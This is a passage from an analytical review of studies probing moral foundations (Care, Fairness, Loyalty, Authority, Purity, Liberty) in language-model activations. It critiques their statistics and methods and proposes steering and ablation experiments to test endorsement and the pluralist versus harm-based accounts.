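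The study then compared this difference with those from the other nine ways of splitting the six foundations into two groups of three. With only ten possible splits, the smallest possible *p*-value was .10, which is above the usual limit of .05, so no data could have produced a significant result. The *p*-values in the main model were .40 to .80, so the predicted split never ranked higher than fourth. Reblitz-Richardson rightly reports this as no evidence for the grouping and doesn't claim that the grouping is absent.

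Adding Liberty, which the 2009 version of the grouping didn't include, may have mattered more than the weak test. Sentences about oppression often describe someone in power controlling someone else, which would place them close to sentences about authority. The study reports the cosines for three layers, so readers can repeat the comparison without Liberty.

| Layer | Within groups, six foundations | Between groups, six foundations | Within groups, no Liberty | Between groups, no Liberty |
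|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .217 | .216 | .220 | .186 |
| 7 | .265 | .260 | .283 | .241 |
| 15 | .266 | .259 | .294 | .225 |

Without Liberty, the cosines are higher within the groups than between them at all three layers. Of the ten possible ways to split five foundations into a pair and a trio, the predicted split ranks first at layer 0 and second at the other two layers. This isn't significant either, and three layers of one model are hardly independent. But the study's near-zero differences do depend on which group Liberty is assigned to.

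At layers 7 and 15, the best split puts Care and Purity on one side and Fairness, Loyalty and Authority on the other. Reblitz-Richardson also notes that Care and Purity tend to cluster together, and suggests that both concern protection, of people for Care and of sacred things for Purity. But the cosine between them is below average at all three printed layers, so they probably end up together because the other three foundations are closer to one another.

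#### What the vignette-based study found

Yu and colleagues tested a larger set of models and also did not find the predicted groups. In 12 of their 14 models, Purity stood apart from the other foundations, and Fairness was closer to Authority than to Care. Loyalty and Authority were close together in all 14. The researchers describe the overall pattern as Care and Purity each standing alone, with Fairness, Loyalty and Authority between them.

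That is close to the pattern in the OLMo cosines once Liberty is left out, although the two studies measured different things. One measured angles between directions, and the other measured how far apart Reddit comments about two foundations scored. The main disagreement is over Care and Purity, which one study pairs and the other keeps apart, and several differences in method could produce it:

- The vignettes for Purity are mostly about sexual or disgusting acts, which gives them a distinctive subject. Neutral twins remove much of a sentence's subject from its direction, but subtracting one foundation's vignettes from another's leaves it in.
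- Purity is the rarest label in the Reddit corpus, and chance inflates the distance measure most when there are few comments. This would make Purity look more isolated than it is, though it can hardly explain a distance as large as .82.
- Yu and colleagues used the activation at the last token, while Reblitz-Richardson averaged over the whole sentence. The last token may carry more of the model's reading of the sentence, and the average more of its vocabulary.
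- Yu and colleagues report each pair of foundations at whichever layer separates it most, so different pairs can come from different layers.

Running both methods on the same model and the same sentences would show which of these matters.

In the first version of their paper, Yu and colleagues attributed the closeness of Fairness, Loyalty and Authority in Llama to safety training, which might teach a model to treat being fair, helpful and obedient as the same thing. Their later results are evidence against safety training being the main cause for Loyalty and Authority, because those two were also close in all seven base models, which had no safety training.

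#### A prediction about people

A more basic problem with looking for the two groups in a model's activations is that the grouping came from differences between people. Loyalty and Authority are in one group because Americans who score high on Loyalty also tend to score high on Authority. The cosine between two directions instead measures whether texts about the two foundations have similar effects on a model.

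Two traits can often occur in the same people without the texts about them being similar. People who ski are probably more likely than others to own a piano, because both cost money, but sentences about skis and pianos have little in common. Similarly, Loyalty and Purity could go together in American questionnaires because religious conservatives value both, even if texts about treason don't resemble texts about dirt. Most of the populations that Atari and colleagues studied outside the United States didn't show the two groups of foundations. A model that doesn't show them could therefore still distinguish the foundations, and a model that does might only reflect the fact that people write about loyalty and authority in similar settings.

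Steering would test the original prediction more closely. If the binding foundations belong together, steering a model towards Loyalty should raise its scores for Authority and Purity more than those for Care and Fairness.

### Pluralism and the harm-based account

The first version of *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* goes further by taking a side in a debate about human psychology. Moral foundations theory is pluralist: it explains moral judgment by several separate concerns, while the harm-based account explains it by perceived harm alone. Yu and colleagues argue that their results give "computational support for pluralist frameworks" because models separate moral content along several directions rather than a single scale of harm.

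Almost any two distinct topics have separable directions in a language model. Burns, dog bites and poisoning would each have their own, since sentences about them use different words and describe different events, yet all three are harms. A defender of the harm-based account can therefore accept that eating off a corpse and insulting a judge are different subjects with different directions. The account is a claim about why people judge both to be wrong, and separate directions don't test that claim.

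The shared component that Reblitz-Richardson measured might be perceived harm, but it might also be wrongness, emotion or the presence of a victim in the sentence, so the overlap between directions doesn't settle the question in favour of harm either.

If separation were evidence for pluralism, a lack of separation would be evidence against it. In the same version of the paper, Llama's Reddit comments about Loyalty and Authority were .007 apart, compared with 1.661 for Care and Loyalty. The researchers attribute the small distance to training and say that their results do not directly test the theory as an account of human morality. They are right to be cautious, and the same caution applies to the foundations that do separate.

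The two accounts do make different predictions about judgments. A researcher could find a direction for perceived harm, using acts that people have rated for how much they hurt someone, and delete it while a model judges the Purity vignettes. If the model's Purity judgments depend on perceived harm, it should rate the Purity acts as much less wrong. If Purity is a separate concern, those judgments should mostly stay the same, while judgments of the Care vignettes change. The experiment would also need to delete random directions as a control. It would show how a model judges after learning from human writing, which is indirect evidence about how people judge.

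### From a category to an endorsement

If all four premises held for Loyalty, the model would have an internal category for it, but its answers might still go against Loyalty every time. The direction measures how much a text concerns Loyalty, not whether the model favors it.

Dilemmas bear more directly on a model's values, because they set two foundations against each other. In Reblitz-Richardson's study, a dilemma's direction overlapped more with the directions of its own two foundations than with those of others, though this overlap made up only 9.1% of the dilemma's direction on average. Dilemmas that shared a foundation had more similar directions than those that didn't (.273 compared with .196). The two foundations contributed about equally to the overlap in 14 of the 15 pairs, but Purity contributed more than Fairness when those two were paired.

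The study interprets this balance as a sign that the model represents the moral conflict and hasn't resolved it. But each dilemma mentions both foundations, and the probes only had to tell dilemmas from neutral sentences, so one would expect a balanced direction from a model that registers what a text is about. Nobody asked the model to choose, so the result can't show whether it had a preference. The remaining 91% of the direction may partly reflect conflict, but the study suggests that it also reflects the difference between stories and plain statements. Testing stories that involve one foundation and no conflict would help separate the effect of conflict from the effect of storytelling.

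Researchers would need evidence about a model's choices to say that it endorses Loyalty. For example, an employee might find out that a friend at work has been padding expense claims. The model would have to favour standing by the friend in most cases like this, across many wordings and without being given a persona. If the Loyalty direction is responsible, pushing against it should make the model more willing to recommend reporting the friend, while a push of the same size in a random direction should not. Pushing against the Loyalty direction should also leave the model's advice on dilemmas unrelated to loyalty unchanged.

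The researchers would also have to separate the model's own verdict from the subject of the text. Every version of the expenses case concerns loyalty, so a direction that only detects the subject would give them all similar scores. A direction connected with endorsement should score differently just before the model recommends silence than just before it recommends reporting. Its score should also differ when the model is asked for its own advice rather than what a gang leader would advise.

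The trolley problems in the neuron audit could help test whether the model favours its own side. In 16 of them, Dasdan and colleagues changed only who was on the tracks, for example five people who share "your" faith and one who doesn't, and then the reverse. A model that favours its own side should be more likely to recommend pulling the lever in the first case than in the second. Across all 31 trolley problems, the model recommended intervening 19 times, recommended against it once and gave no definite answer 11 times. Dasdan and colleagues analysed only one answer per prompt, so a difference between two versions could be due to chance. They also recorded the answers and the neuron activity in separate runs, so nobody can match an answer to the activity that produced it. Recording the two together, a hundred times per prompt, would fix both problems.
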